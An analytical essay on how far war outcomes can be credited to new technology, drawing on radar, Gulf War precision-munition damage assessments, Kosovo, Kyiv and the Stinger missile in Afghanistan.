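# How reliably can analysts attribute war outcomes to a new technology?

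## What it means to say that a technology decided a war

Historians, armed forces and governments have long tried to work out how much a new technology contributed to the result of a war. The answer affects what armies buy, how they train and what they expect of the next war. An attribution is a claim that a stated factor caused a stated part of a military result. The factor may be a technology, such as radar or a guided bomb, or something else, such as training or fuel. Attributions are hard to test because a war happens only once, many things affect it, and the army with the newest weapons often has other advantages.

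A well-known example concerns radar. During the Second World War the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed more than 100 radar systems for the Allies. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which inherited many of its staff and much of its way of working, repeats a common saying in its account of those years: the atomic bomb ended the war, but "it was radar that won the war". That can mean at least four things:

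- The Allies would have lost without radar.
- Radar was enough by itself to bring victory.
- Radar changed something by some amount, such as the number of ships sunk or the time the war took.
- Radar deserves some share of the credit for the victory.

People often confuse these four claims, though they are very different. A technology can be necessary without deciding a war. The Allied armies could not have won without boots, but nobody says that boots won the war. If radar had been sufficient, the Allies could have won without the Soviet army, which no historian believes. A claim about amounts is the most modest of the four and the easiest to check. A claim about shares sounds natural, but its meaning is hard to define when the factors only work together, as a later section explains.

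The laboratory's own evidence consists of counts of ships and submarines sunk. German submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942. In September and October 1943 together they sank nine, while aircraft carrying radar destroyed 25 submarines. The drop was striking, but November 1942 was the worst month of the war for shipping lost to submarines, so almost any later month would look good by comparison. Between the two dates the Allies also deployed more long-range aircraft and escort carriers in the Atlantic and resumed reading German naval codes. Radar plainly helped, but these figures don't show how much of the fall it caused, and the Atlantic was only one part of the war.

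### Levels of outcome

An engagement is a single fight between units, usually lasting minutes or hours. A battle is a connected group of engagements, a campaign is a series of battles and movements towards one goal, and a war is the whole contest, ending in a political result. A claim's level of outcome is whichever of these four it is about.

A technology can have a large effect at one level of war without changing the outcome at the next. Suppose two armies start with 1,000 tanks each and each lose 100 a month. Army A builds no replacements, while army B builds 300 a month. A new gunsight then lets A destroy 200 enemy tanks a month instead of 100, while its own losses stay the same. This is a huge effect in an engagement, but A still runs out of tanks after ten months. B then has 2,000 tanks, instead of the 3,000 it would have had without A's new gunsight.

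If B builds only 50 tanks a month, A runs out first without the gunsight, and B has 500 left. With the gunsight, B runs out during the seventh month, while A still has about 330. The gunsight is equally good in both wars, but it changes the winner only in the one where B builds fewer tanks. Real losses do not stay constant as armies shrink, but even someone who had measured the gunsight perfectly on a firing range could not say whether it would decide a war without also knowing how fast the factories could build tanks.

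Gray (2001), in *Weapons for Strategic Effect*, complains that television history confuses "the weapons with which war was decided" with "the weapons which decided the war". He also observes that Germany had the better army in both world wars and lost both. If having the better army does not reliably win a war, there is no reason to expect a single superior device to do so.

### What would have happened otherwise

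Most attributions rest on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one factor had been different and the rest the same. Under the but-for test, familiar from law, a factor counts as a cause if the result would not have occurred without it. Applying the test to radar would require rerunning the war without radar, keeping everything else the same, and seeing who won.

The Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable The Future of War* includes the argument that each war between states is unique, so analysts never have more than one case to study. This seems right about whole wars but too pessimistic about the fighting within them. A long war contains thousands of engagements, some of them fairly similar, with a new weapon present in some and absent in others. Evidence is therefore most plentiful for the outcomes of individual engagements, which people care about least.

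Even in a thought experiment, the but-for test depends on what is assumed to replace the missing factor. In *Two Historians in Technology and War* (Howard and Guilmartin, 1994), Guilmartin notes that some writers have credited the British victory in the Battle of Britain, the air campaign of 1940, to 100-octane petrol. Without it, British fighters would still have flown, but on poorer fuel and with less power, so the relevant counterfactual is a somewhat slower air force rather than no air force. The petrol claim also conflicts with the claim about radar. If radar alone was enough to win the campaign, the British would have won on ordinary petrol, and the petrol fails the but-for test.

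The but-for test also gives odd answers when a result has more than one sufficient cause. Gray thinks the German defeat of 1945 is easy to over-explain, because either bad policy and strategy or the neglect of logistics and intelligence would have been enough to cancel out German skill in operations. If he is right, Germany would still have lost if it had corrected only one of these failings, so the test implies that neither caused the defeat.

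### What else differs between the armies

Wars have many confounders, which are factors that affect the outcome and also tend to be present when a side has the technology. Observers therefore easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

One confounding factor is force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons. Early in the Pacific War, Japanese naval aircraft were better than American ones, but in Gray's account American pilots more than made up the difference with new dogfighting tactics. Skill is a separate factor, meaning how well soldiers and commanders carry out their chosen tactics. Guilmartin gives much weight to the large numbers of well-trained pilots that the American and Commonwealth air forces produced, while Germany and Japan planned their training badly. But the well-trained pilots also had better fuel. Loss rates, the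 share of each force destroyed in a given period, combine the two advantages, so analysts cannot tell from them how much is due to the fuel.

Morale varies greatly between armies, and within one army over time. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* contrasts the French army of 1914, which fought on for years after very heavy early losses, with the French army of 1940, which collapsed in six weeks with fewer than 100,000 combat deaths. Morale is a particularly difficult confounder because a good weapon may raise it, in which case some of the apparent effect of morale is due to the weapon.

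Numbers, logistics and technology go together because the same factories and money produce all three. Howard describes the Second World War as a contest of attrition that the strongest industrial powers won. Germany built some of the most advanced weapons of that war, but Guilmartin points out that its army was so short of petroleum that it depended on horses to move supplies and field guns.

The enemy's conduct also affects the outcome. In early 1991, a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in Operation Desert Storm, with very few losses of its own. *Desert Storm and the Lessons of Learning* (Collins, 1992) lists the ways Iraq helped the coalition. Iraq did not try to disrupt the months-long build-up, although a few armoured raids could have done real harm. It dug its infantry in as if expecting a frontal assault by Iran, and it sent its air force to Iran for safety. Some of the senior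 Iraqi officers who surrendered did not know where the front line was. Collins remarks drily that, given similar conditions, one can confidently predict success in any future air war.

Political aims also matter because they determine how much each side has to achieve. Gray writes that the North Vietnamese army needed equipment good enough to keep it in the war until American political determination gave out, but did not need to defeat the Americans in battle. A side whose technology works very well may still lose if it has set itself the harder task.

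These things tend to accompany new weapons. Rich states can afford guided bombs and also long training courses, spare parts and educated recruits. Armies often give new equipment to their best units first. Collins praises the US Defense Department for protecting its spending on recruiting and keeping good people throughout the decade before Desert Storm, when much of the new equipment also reached the troops. The equipment may also have depended on good people to be effective, and vice versa. That would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the presence or level of another.

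### Who makes the early claims

The first attributions usually appear within months of a war, before anyone has examined the wreckage or the enemy's records, and they often come from people with something to gain. Manufacturers and laboratories want the next contract or a place in history. Each armed service wants credit for the victory because credit brings funding. Collins, writing the year after Desert Storm, warned that the war could not by itself justify a larger or smaller role for any service. Governments like explanations that reflect well on their decisions. The Defense Department's interim report to Congress listed decisive presidential leadership first among its five general lessons, with revolutionary weapons and innovative doctrine second.

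The best documented case from the Gulf War is that of William Perry, a former Under Secretary of Defense. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1991 that new sensors, devices for suppressing air defences and guidance systems for munitions had given American forces a "revolutionary advance in military capability". He attributed their "thousand-to-one" advantage in performance over the Iraqis mainly to technology. Collins notes that Perry had played a key role in developing those systems, and calls his conclusions "at best, incomplete" because they left out how soldiers and machines fitted into doctrine and how good the coalition's strategy was. Collins adds that the American technological edge had been far larger in Vietnam, a war the United States lost.

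Perry's interest in the matter does not make his claim false, and he knew the equipment better than most of his critics did. The critics had interests too. Collins was a serving Army officer, and armies have their own reasons to prefer explanations that emphasize soldiers. The Soviet military defended the quality of the weapons it had sold to Iraq, in effect blaming the users rather than the equipment.

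Journalists gain from telling a simple story, and *Technological Determinisms of Victory at the Battle of Agincourt* (DeVries 2015) gives an example. In 2011 three scientists published tests of four men who walked and ran in replica fifteenth-century armour weighing about 35 kilograms. They found that it was exhausting, and suggested that exhaustion could have contributed to the outcome of medieval battles, along with numbers, the condition of the troops, equipment, strategy and terrain. *The Guardian* left the other factors out of its headline, which said that heavy armour would have exhausted the French at Agincourt, and its subtitle, which called them "Too Knackered to Fight".

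### The debate on technological determinism

Such stories reflect technological determinism, which in military history is the view that the properties of weapons determine how wars go, and that people and institutions follow. J. F. C. Fuller, a British general and early theorist of tank warfare, came close to this view in *Armament and History* (reissued in 1998). He allowed that skill, leadership, strategy and numbers were important in battle, but considered armaments the most decisive factor in ultimate victory. Walton (2019) writes in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that military historians can still tacitly adopt a version of this view, and that soldiers and politicians often see technology as transformative.

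In his 1994 essay "How Much Can Technology Change Warfare?", Michael Howard answers "Quite a lot", but he distinguishes between periods. Before industrialization, he argues, inventions such as the stirrup or the bayonet made only incremental changes, and the fundamental ones came from society and politics. Pikes and bows had existed long before they destroyed the mounted knights of western Europe. They did so once the English and the Swiss were willing to put peasants at the centre of their armies. This changed in the nineteenth century. Repeating rifles and breech-loading guns stopped armies from closing with each other, railways allowed those armies to grow enormously, and the result was the deadlock of the First World War.

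Howard asks how people fight, though, and readers can easily mistake his answer for one about who wins. A technology can change warfare completely without favouring either side. Rifles and railways, for example, transformed the war of 1914 for both sides.

The claim that the English longbow decided battles is about who won. DeVries (1997), in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, challenged the belief that the longbow alone won many of England's medieval battles, which he traces back to at least the sixteenth century. The belief rests on a run of victories that includes Halidon Hill, Crécy, Poitiers and Agincourt. A list of victories is poor evidence, because English armies with longbows also lost, as at Patay in 1429.

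In his later article, DeVries returns to the accounts of Agincourt written at the time or soon after. English writers pay more attention to the bow, but none of them makes it the sole cause of the victory. French writers pay more attention to the armour and were impressed by how well it kept arrows out. As DeVries reads them, the French lost because of the mud and the hand-to-hand fighting in the centre, where the archers had thrown down their bows and taken up other weapons.

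This considerably weakens the idea that the longbow was enough by itself. It does less to weaken the claim that Henry V would have lost without it, because no chronicler could observe what would have happened otherwise. An English chaplain who was present counted about 900 men-at-arms and 5,000 archers. (The historian Anne Curry thinks his total is too low, but no one disputes that archers were the great majority.) Without the archers, Henry would have had less than a sixth of his army and would very probably have lost, but that would be an effect of numbers. To isolate the effect of the bow, analysts have to imagine a battle in which the same 5,000 men carried crossbows or spears, which no source describes.

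In *Is military technology deterministic?*, Roland (2020) weighs DeVries's arguments against those of David Zimmerman, who writes about war since the Industrial Revolution, and concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. That is surely correct, but a weapon that raised an army's chance of winning from 30 to 80 per cent would still be the most important fact about the war, even though it would not have determined the outcome.

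Sceptics of technology mostly leave room for such cases. Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier and historian, did not think technology itself had decided success or failure on the battlefield, but he thought nuclear weapons might be an exception, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018). Gray believes that training, leadership or numbers can usually make up for worse equipment, provided the equipment is good enough. But German and American submarines entered the Second World War with torpedoes that often failed to explode, and he finds it hard to imagine a tactic that would have compensated for them.

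Analysts must therefore determine case by case how large the effect was in a given war, and they have tried several methods. They have counted what a weapon destroyed, checked whether events happened in the order the claim requires, and compared armies that used the same weapon differently. They have also simulated a battle on a computer with one factor removed, developed rules for dividing credit among causes that act together, and analyzed hundreds of battles statistically. Counting is the oldest method and the one armed forces trust most readily.

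## Counting what the weapon destroyed: precision munitions from 1991 to 2022

The most direct way to credit a weapon is to count what it destroyed. Armed forces do this during a war to decide which targets to attack again, and call it damage assessment. After the war, people use the same counts to argue about what won it.

The fullest checks on such counts concern precision munitions, the bombs, shells and missiles that steer towards a target after release. American forces used thousands of them against Iraq in 1991, and two official inquiries later examined the records. The Air Force commissioned the first, the Gulf War Air Power Survey, from civilian and military analysts, whose *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993) covers the bombing and its results. The second, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), came from the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes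 for Congress.

### From a bomb to a number

The Gulf War Air Power Survey distinguishes two causal links, one from the flight or bomb to the physical damage and the other from the damage to the attack's purpose. Its example is a bomb that kills Saddam Hussein, as planned. If a successor with the same aims took over at once, Iraq would still be in Kuwait. Damage assessment covers only the first link, and even that proved difficult to assess.

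The first evidence is usually the pilot's report. A pilot flying high and fast sees a flash and some smoke, and may mistake a near miss for a kill. Air Force analysts in 1991 expected such errors and used rules of thumb to discount the reports. According to GAO, they credited one tank for every three that pilots of the A-10 attack aircraft claimed, and one for every two that F-111F crews claimed without conclusive video.

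Cockpit video is better evidence, but Central Command's air staff adopted it as a source only during the campaign. *Airpower against an Army* (Andrews) describes this as one of six changes the staff made within a week, after the first attacks on Iraq's elite Republican Guard had achieved little. Infrared video flares when the bomb explodes, so a close miss can look like a hit. A truck or a self-propelled gun can also look like a tank. The public saw only a selection of the videos, which couldn't show what share of the bombs missed. *Lessons of the Gulf War* (Rochlin and Demchak 1991) opens by quoting *Newsweek*, which expected Americans to remember the tape of the first air attack, "replayed endlessly" on television, above everything else in the war.

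Photographs from satellites and aircraft can make bomb damage look lighter or heavier than it is. A bomb that pierced a concrete aircraft shelter might leave a neat hole about a yard wide and wreck everything inside. Analysts in Washington, used to seeing craters in Vietnam, tended to record this as light damage. At Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, by contrast, an American team inspected a shelter after the war that seemed untouched until they walked round the back and found that two bombs had hit it. Neither had got through, and even the fluorescent lights were intact. Destroyed tanks could also be hard to identify, because one that blew up completely could leave pieces too small and scattered to recognize from above.

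This was an old problem. In a week of raids on the German aircraft industry in February 1944, American bombers damaged or destroyed about 75 per cent of the factory buildings they attacked. Allied intelligence estimated that Germany produced 655 single-engined fighters the following month, but it actually produced 1,581. Most of the machine tools had survived under the rubble, and the Germans dug them out and dispersed them.

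Wrecks are the best evidence, but only the side that holds the ground can examine them, and only after a delay. By then one side may have towed some vehicles away, and soldiers may have blown up others to keep the enemy from taking them.

Counts of destroyed targets can be wrong even when every bomb hits. Suppose an army parks 20 real tanks among 10 dummies. On the first night, pilots hit six tanks and four dummies, and report ten tanks destroyed. On the second night, they hit six tanks and report them all destroyed, but three were already wrecks that had not burned and looked intact from the air. The pilots have honestly reported 16 tanks destroyed, but the army has lost nine.

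Commanders in 1991 planned to destroy half of the Iraqi armour and artillery in the Kuwait theatre before the ground attack, so the count of losses helped to set the date. Around the second week of February, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported that it could confirm far fewer losses than Central Command was claiming. The Gulf War Air Power Survey calls this disagreement perhaps the main controversy over damage assessment in the air campaign.

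### What the first claims measured

GAO puts precision munitions at 8 per cent of the munitions used in the bombing, but elsewhere gives a ratio of one guided to 19 unguided, which would be 5 per cent. Precision munitions accounted for about 84 per cent of the cost. An ordinary unguided bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided one more than $30,000.

Texas Instruments, which made the Paveway guidance kits for laser-guided bombs, said the bombs were only 5 per cent of the ordnance but accounted for nearly half of the targets destroyed. People infer from figures like this that a weapon won a war. The company's figure may be right, but GAO could not confirm it because nobody had recorded which munition destroyed which target. Several types of aircraft often dropped several types of bomb on the same place before anyone photographed it. The Defense Intelligence Agency had assessed damage at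 only 357 of the 862 strategic targets with records of attacks.

Other claims were accurate but described something less impressive than they appeared to. The Defense Department reported a 98 per cent success rate for Tomahawk cruise missiles, but this was the share that launched successfully. A later study by naval and intelligence analysts found that, among the missiles they could assess, about as many failed to arrive as hit their targets. The analysts counted a missile as a hit even if it landed some distance away and a fragment scratched the target.

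The best documented case is the F-117 stealth aircraft. The Defense Department said that 80 per cent of its bombs had hit. GAO reviewed the wing's database, which listed 1,677 hits, and found that 535 of them, or 32 per cent, lacked supporting video or conflicted with other entries. One reported hit carried the remark "Hit on wrong bunker". In peacetime training the wing had treated a miss of more than three feet as a gross error, but in the war it counted a hit if the bomb had probably done the enemy some harm, even if it struck the wrong target.

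If all the doubtful cases were misses, the hit rate would fall to about 55 per cent. That is surely too low, because the database gave the distance from the aiming point for 360 of the reported hits, and half of those bombs had landed within five metres, close enough to wreck most targets. But the F-117s dropped no bombs on a quarter of their planned strikes, mainly because of bad weather. Multiplying the hit rate by the share of planned strikes in which bombs were dropped gives a chance of between 41 and 60 per cent that a planned strike would hit its target.

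The figures of 80, 55 and 41 per cent all describe the same aircraft in the same six weeks. Someone judging the guidance system should look only at the bombs dropped, while a planner deciding how many aircraft to send also needs to count the flights that turned back. The Defense Department replied that even two bombs in five on target was a great leap in accuracy. The department understated its case, because two in five was the lowest estimate for planned strikes, including those on which no bomb fell.

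The slogan "one target, one bomb" did not describe what happened in a sample of 20 targets that aircraft had attacked with the most advanced laser-guided bombs. GAO found that every target had received more than one, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. These figures don't show how many bombs were necessary, because cautious planners may order a second one before they know what the first has done.

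The auditors' findings angered supporters of the Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's editorial *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked the unclassified 1996 summary for giving the impression that stealth aircraft and precision munitions had performed no better than older and cheaper systems. The summary had said that the data did not validate the claims for guided munitions "without qualification". Readers could easily mistake this statement about poor data for a finding that the weapons made no difference.

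I think the evidence on small fixed targets favours the magazine's side, and some of it comes from the auditors themselves. They cite a study of a few bridges attacked with either guided or unguided bombs and photographed in time to tell the results apart. Destroying a bridge took substantially more unguided bombs than guided ones.

Their broader comparison is less informative. Targets that the coalition destroyed received on average 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions, while those it did not fully destroy received 9 tons of guided and 54 tons of unguided. But commanders send more bombs to a target that has survived the first attack, so a high tonnage may result from earlier failed attacks as well as contribute to the target's destruction.

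### How many tanks?

According to Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, Iraqi forces in the theatre lost an average of about 48 per cent of their tanks, about 30 per cent of their armoured troop carriers and just under 60 per cent of their artillery during the air campaign. Some units lost nearly all their tanks and others almost none, and the Republican Guard, the best equipped part of the army, lost less than 24 per cent. About 2,000 tanks survived.

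The CIA's separate count of 12 divisions shows much the same pattern. The agency judged that aircraft had destroyed 1,135 of those divisions' 2,665 tanks, or 43 per cent, before the ground war. The three Guard divisions lost 13, 23 and 30 per cent of their tanks. The nine regular divisions lost 48 per cent on average, which happens to match Biddle's figure for the whole force.

The difference was partly deliberate. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, regarded the Guard as a centre of Iraq's power, but he also ordered the heaviest possible losses among the front-line troops, whom his own soldiers would meet first. An average for the whole army is therefore a poor measure of what its best divisions could still do.

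The CIA's method was also likely to produce too high a count. Its analysts compared aerial photographs and counted any tank that had not moved during the air campaign as a loss to air attack. Some of these tanks had probably broken down, and the crews of others had left.

US Army specialists examined 163 tanks on the ground after the war. They found no sign of an enemy hit on 78, which the Iraqis had abandoned intact or blown up themselves. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, 28 of them from the air, so at most 28 of the 163 tanks, about one in six, had been hit by an air-launched weapon. That is far below 43 per cent, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the inspectors took whatever tanks they could find, including losses from the ground fighting. Abandoned tanks may explain much of the gap, since the CIA would have counted them as destroyed from the air and the Army as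 undamaged.

Precision bombs destroyed dug-in tanks, which few airmen had expected before the war. From the night of 5 February, F-111F crews dropped 500-pound laser-guided bombs on individual vehicles, which they called "tank plinking". After watching videos of the attacks, crews and planners believed that most of these bombs had destroyed something. Analysts later re-examined the attacks on three Guard divisions and could match only 35 to 45 per cent of the likely craters to a destroyed or immobilized vehicle. Including the 15 to 20 per cent of bombs that had gone wide, the success rate was about one in three.

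The Gulf War Air Power Survey still rightly regards this as a considerable achievement. It also depended on a change in how forces were used, because the aircraft and the bombs had been there since the first night of the war.

### Scud launchers and Patriot missiles

Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, which drove away after each shot. The coalition put great effort into finding the launchers. Rochlin and Demchak, writing within weeks of the ceasefire, estimated that the search took up 15 per cent of all aircraft missions. Crews believed at the time that they were destroying launchers, but neither official inquiry could confirm that any had been destroyed.

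Conditions were nearly ideal because the coalition controlled the air and each launch lit up the night sky. Controllers sent F-15s to launch sites 42 times, but the crews located a target well enough to drop bombs in only eight cases.

Some analysts thought the hunt had worked anyway by forcing the Iraqis to hide, an effect that a count of destroyed launchers would miss. Iraq fired about five Scuds a day in the first ten days, then about one a day until the last week, when the rate rose to three. The Defense Department and the Gulf War Air Power Survey credited the hunt with the earlier drop. GAO was doubtful because the number of launches on a given day was not consistently related to the number of flights against them. I don't find this a strong objection, because commanders had reason to send more aircraft when more missiles were flying, which would hide any deterrent effect in the daily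 figures. But the rise in the last week is harder to explain if the hunt had suppressed the launchers.

The US Army's Patriot missile, used against the Scuds, had an even better reputation during the war. Collins still took its success for granted in the autumn of 1992, although the Army had by then lowered its estimates of how many Scuds the Patriot had stopped. Outside critics argued that it had destroyed very few warheads, perhaps none.

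Much of the dispute was over what counts as an interception. Patriots exploded near their targets, and on television any explosion close to a Scud looked like a kill. But Iraq's modified Scuds often broke up by themselves on the way down, and a Patriot could tear apart a missile's body while the warhead continued to the ground. Defenders of the Patriot also argued that it had reassured the Israeli public and helped to keep Israel out of the war. If so, it achieved something important whether or not it hit anything, but that is different from the claim made in 1991 that it was intercepting Scuds.

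### Kosovo and Kyiv

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to force its army and police out of Kosovo. NATO reported destroying far more tanks than investigators later found wrecked there. Critics of the bombing blamed decoys and double counting. NATO's defenders answered that the Yugoslav army had taken damaged vehicles with it when it withdrew.

If there is no wreck, the tank may never have been hit, or it may have been hit and then towed away. A reliable list of the tanks that went in and those that came out in working order would help analysts determine which happened.

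The argument over tanks also concerned only part of the campaign. Yugoslavia's government accepted NATO's terms with most of its army intact, after attacks on bridges, power stations and factories in Serbia and under growing diplomatic pressure. Because this political result may not have depended on tank losses, analysts cannot infer from even the lowest count that the bombing failed, or from a high count that precision attacks on the army brought about the agreement.

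Russia's failure to take Kyiv in early 2022 led to a similar argument about anti-tank missiles. Early accounts gave much of the credit to Western-supplied shoulder-fired missiles such as the American Javelin. In a later study of the fighting from February to July 2022, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research centre, stressed Ukraine's artillery instead.

Counting kills from video overstates the missiles' share, because a soldier who fires one is close enough to film the result, while a gun crew many kilometres away may never see what its shells hit. But missiles can matter more than their share of kills suggests. A few hits at the head of a column can stop the vehicles behind it and leave them exposed to artillery, and a count of burnt-out vehicles would then credit the guns with almost all of the losses.

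### What a correct count leaves open

Suppose that analysts solved all these problems and found that guided bombs had destroyed 600 of an enemy's 1,000 tanks, or 60 per cent. To find the bombs' effect, they would also need to estimate what would have happened without them. If unguided bombs, artillery and the attackers' own tanks would have destroyed 500 anyway, the guided bombs made a difference of 100. If the enemy would have lost the war with all 1,000 tanks still running, the guided bombs made no difference to who won, though they may have saved many of the attackers' lives. Analysts need the same kind of estimate to judge the effect of drones from the shares of casualties that people now attribute to them.

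Rochlin and Demchak thought the United States would probably have won in 1991 even with fewer and less advanced weapons. They offered no calculation, but the coalition had such large advantages that it is hard to disagree. Whether it would have won with so few losses is much less clear, and analysts can't determine that from a count of destroyed vehicles either.

Sometimes an attack destroys its target but has little effect on the fighting. The CIA estimated that air attacks put more than 90 per cent of Iraq's oil-refining capacity out of action. According to GAO, this had no significant military effect on Iraqi ground forces, because the units already had enough fuel for weeks or months. Attacks on bridges and roads cut the capacity of the highways from Baghdad to the front to about a tenth of its earlier level. But Iraq had stored some 300,000 tons of ammunition in the theatre, the coalition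 destroyed only about 10 per cent of it before the ground war, and most units stayed adequately supplied. In a longer war the stocks would have run down, and the same attacks on bridges might have been decisive.

At other times the planners' target list is incomplete. The coalition fully destroyed 76 per cent of the known nuclear, biological and chemical sites whose damage it assessed. But it had identified less than 15 per cent of Iraq's nuclear facilities, so the nuclear programme survived almost intact.

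Defenders of precision bombing reasonably reply that counting destroyed equipment misses the fear, desertion and paralysis that bombs also cause. An army can collapse while most of its equipment still works. The tanks that Army inspectors found abandoned intact fit this view, since a crew that has watched neighbouring tanks explode one by one at night may well flee. US Army intelligence officers summarizing Iraqi prisoners' statements wrote that desertion was already widespread before the air campaign, but that in some units "the genuine foot race north" began when the bombs fell.

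Fear probably explains a good deal about how the conscripts near the border behaved, but it explains less about the Republican Guard. Biddle points out that Guard units moved into new positions after weeks of bombing and fought there, which crews who had deserted could not have done. He also suggests that the conscripts may never have had much will to fight, so fear seems to have had the most effect on the troops who were least committed to begin with.

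It is also unclear how much of the fear came from precision. More than nine-tenths of the munitions were unguided, and B-52 bombers alone dropped over 25,000 tons. To separate the effects of guided and unguided bombs, analysts would need to compare units that had faced mainly one kind with similar units that had faced mainly the other, but the campaign mixed the two almost everywhere.

Paralysis is even harder to measure. The coalition destroyed more than half of the leadership and communications targets that it assessed, but Saddam Hussein could still send orders to his forces. The Gulf War Air Power Survey concluded that the evidence did not allow even a rough estimate of how badly the bombing had disrupted Iraqi communications. Collins reports that senior Iraqi officers who surrendered had no idea how many of their men the coalition was holding. He attributes the confusion of Iraqi commanders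 partly to the coalition's deception plan and partly to their own failings. The bombing of telephone exchanges may also have contributed. Analysts who studied Iraq in 1993 did not have the access to Iraqi records that analysts of the bombing of Germany had to captured documents after 1945.

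## Checking the order of events: Stinger missiles and interrupted supplies

A cause must come before its effect. If a new weapon changed the course of a war, the change should begin after the weapon arrives, grow as it spreads, and fade if it is taken away or stops working. Checking this takes little more than two lists of dates, so it is one of the easiest ways to test an attribution. The test is better at refuting claims than at confirming them, because other events after the weapon's arrival could also have caused the change.

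The classic case is the Stinger, an American heat-seeking missile that one person can fire at an aircraft from the shoulder. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to prop up a communist government and spent nine years fighting the mujahideen, the Afghan resistance. The United States armed the mujahideen through Pakistan and began sending them Stingers in 1986. *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth*, an article in The Diplomat, quotes a 1988 CBS News report that the missile was "generally credited with having won the war". Charlie Wilson, a congressman who had pushed for more money for the mujahideen, said the Stinger won the war by making Soviet helicopters useless, which forced Soviet soldiers to fight on foot, where nobody could beat the mujahideen.

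In Wilson's explanation, Stingers shot down Soviet aircraft, the losses changed how the Soviets fought, and that change led them to leave. Each step concerns a different level of outcome and has its own dates.

### When the Soviet leaders decided to leave

Soviet records that became public after the Cold War give a fairly full chronology of the withdrawal. Most of these dates come from Savranskaya and Blanton (2009), in *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989*:

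- 14 March 1985: Mikhail Gorbachev, leader for three days, tells the Afghan president that Soviet troops cannot stay forever.
- 17 October 1985: the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, decides in principle to withdraw.
- 26 June 1986: Gorbachev tells the Politburo that the decision is firm, and proposes bringing some troops home early.
- 25 September 1986: the mujahideen fire their first Stingers.
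- 13 November 1986: Gorbachev tells the Politburo that all troops must be out within two years.
- Autumn 1987: the leadership settles on an actual timetable.
- 8 February 1988: Gorbachev announces the withdrawal.
- 15 February 1989: the last troops leave.

The Soviet leadership decided in principle to withdraw from Afghanistan eleven months before the first Stinger was fired, so the missile cannot have caused that decision. Some historians date the real decision later. *The Limits of Soviet Airpower* (Westermann, 1999) places it at the November 1986 Politburo meeting, seven weeks after the first firings, and allows that the missile may have played some role. But notes of that meeting by Gorbachev's adviser Chernyaev (1986, *Politburo on Afghanistan*) are evidence against the later date. In them, Gorbachev tells his colleagues that they are following a line agreed in October 1985 and complains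 that they have made no progress with it.

The notes also record why the leaders wanted to leave. The head of the KGB said that the army had failed to seal the border. Marshal Akhromeyev said that Soviet soldiers had set foot on every square kilometre of the country, but the enemy came back whenever they left. He added that most Afghans now supported the other side. Nobody in the notes mentions the Stinger or aircraft losses. This omission is only weak evidence, because these are one man's notes and not a transcript.

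The men in the room may not have known about the missile. In December a Soviet general told reporters that his forces had registered the first use of a Stinger at the end of November, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Afghans Have U.S. Stinger Missiles, Soviet Confirms*. But he may have been saying only what the army was ready to admit. In the usual account, which Kunkle (2023) repeats in *The Cobra and the Mongoose*, five missiles brought down three helicopter gunships on 25 September, and the army would have noticed those losses.

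Dates can mislead when people act on what they expect. A government might withdraw because it knows a dangerous weapon is coming. Leonard Leshuk pointed out in a 1989 analysis (reposted on a defence forum by LETHALFORCE, 2011, in *Stinger missiles in Afghanistan*) that Western newspapers were describing the Stinger's successes in Afghanistan at least six months before any had arrived. Those newspaper reports would have given Moscow warning in early 1986, still too late to affect the decision of October 1985.

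### Whether the missile sped the exit

In *Political Science Quarterly* in 1999, Alan Kuperman made the best-known scholarly case against crediting the missile with the Soviet withdrawal. He argued that Gorbachev had already decided to withdraw, and that Soviet countermeasures made the Stinger much less effective within months. Defenders of the programme, among them Milton Bearden, who ran the CIA's side of it from Pakistan, described the missile as a force multiplier that lifted the fighters' morale. On this view, it made staying harder for the Soviets and so hastened their withdrawal.

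The chronology does not refute this weaker claim. A government can take years to withdraw after deciding to leave, and events during that time can speed up the withdrawal. But it is hard to know how long the Soviets would have taken without the missile.

In November 1986, when few Stingers were in the field, Gorbachev said he wanted all Soviet troops out of Afghanistan within two years. Most of the missile's use came after that, and the last troops left about two years and three months after he set the target. The target is only a rough guide to when they would have left without the Stinger, because politicians often miss their targets and he might have missed this one by more. Still, anyone who says that the missile sped up the withdrawal has to explain why it ended slightly later than planned.

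Losing more helicopters might not have hastened the Soviet exit. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Soviet leaders delayed mainly because they feared that the withdrawal would look like a humiliating retreat and because they wanted to leave a stable and friendly government behind. Heavier losses strengthen the case for leaving, but they also make leaving look more like a defeat and make the friendly government harder to save.

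### Aircraft lost

A 1993 US Army yearbook credited the mujahideen with shooting down 269 aircraft in about 340 firings, a success rate of 79 per cent. The figures came from the fighters. Pakistani intelligence, which handed out the missiles, counted 187 firings up to August 1987 and said that three quarters had hit.

Leshuk gives an example of how such a count could go wrong. A British journalist saw a missile burst near a helicopter more than three kilometres away. The helicopter trailed some smoke and made a controlled descent behind a ridge. The journalist reported a confirmed kill, although nobody heard a crash or went to look for a wreck.

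The total of 269 is also hard to reconcile with other records. Soviet figures for 1987 and 1988 list 98 aircraft lost to all causes. Even if Stingers shot down all of them, the other 171 must have belonged to the Afghan government or been shot down in the last three months of 1986. A defector put that government's losses at 164 in the first four years of the war. The Soviet figures may be too low, since the Soviet military had reasons to play down the missile, but they would have to be far too low to be consistent with a total of 269.

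Leshuk puts the success rate at 20 per cent at most. He divides 150 aircraft, the most he thinks Stingers could have shot down, by 800 firings. But he estimated the 800 himself, from how many missiles the Americans delivered and how many were found after the war. His rate is therefore not much more reliable than the one he criticises, though his maximum of 150 aircraft is more believable than 269.

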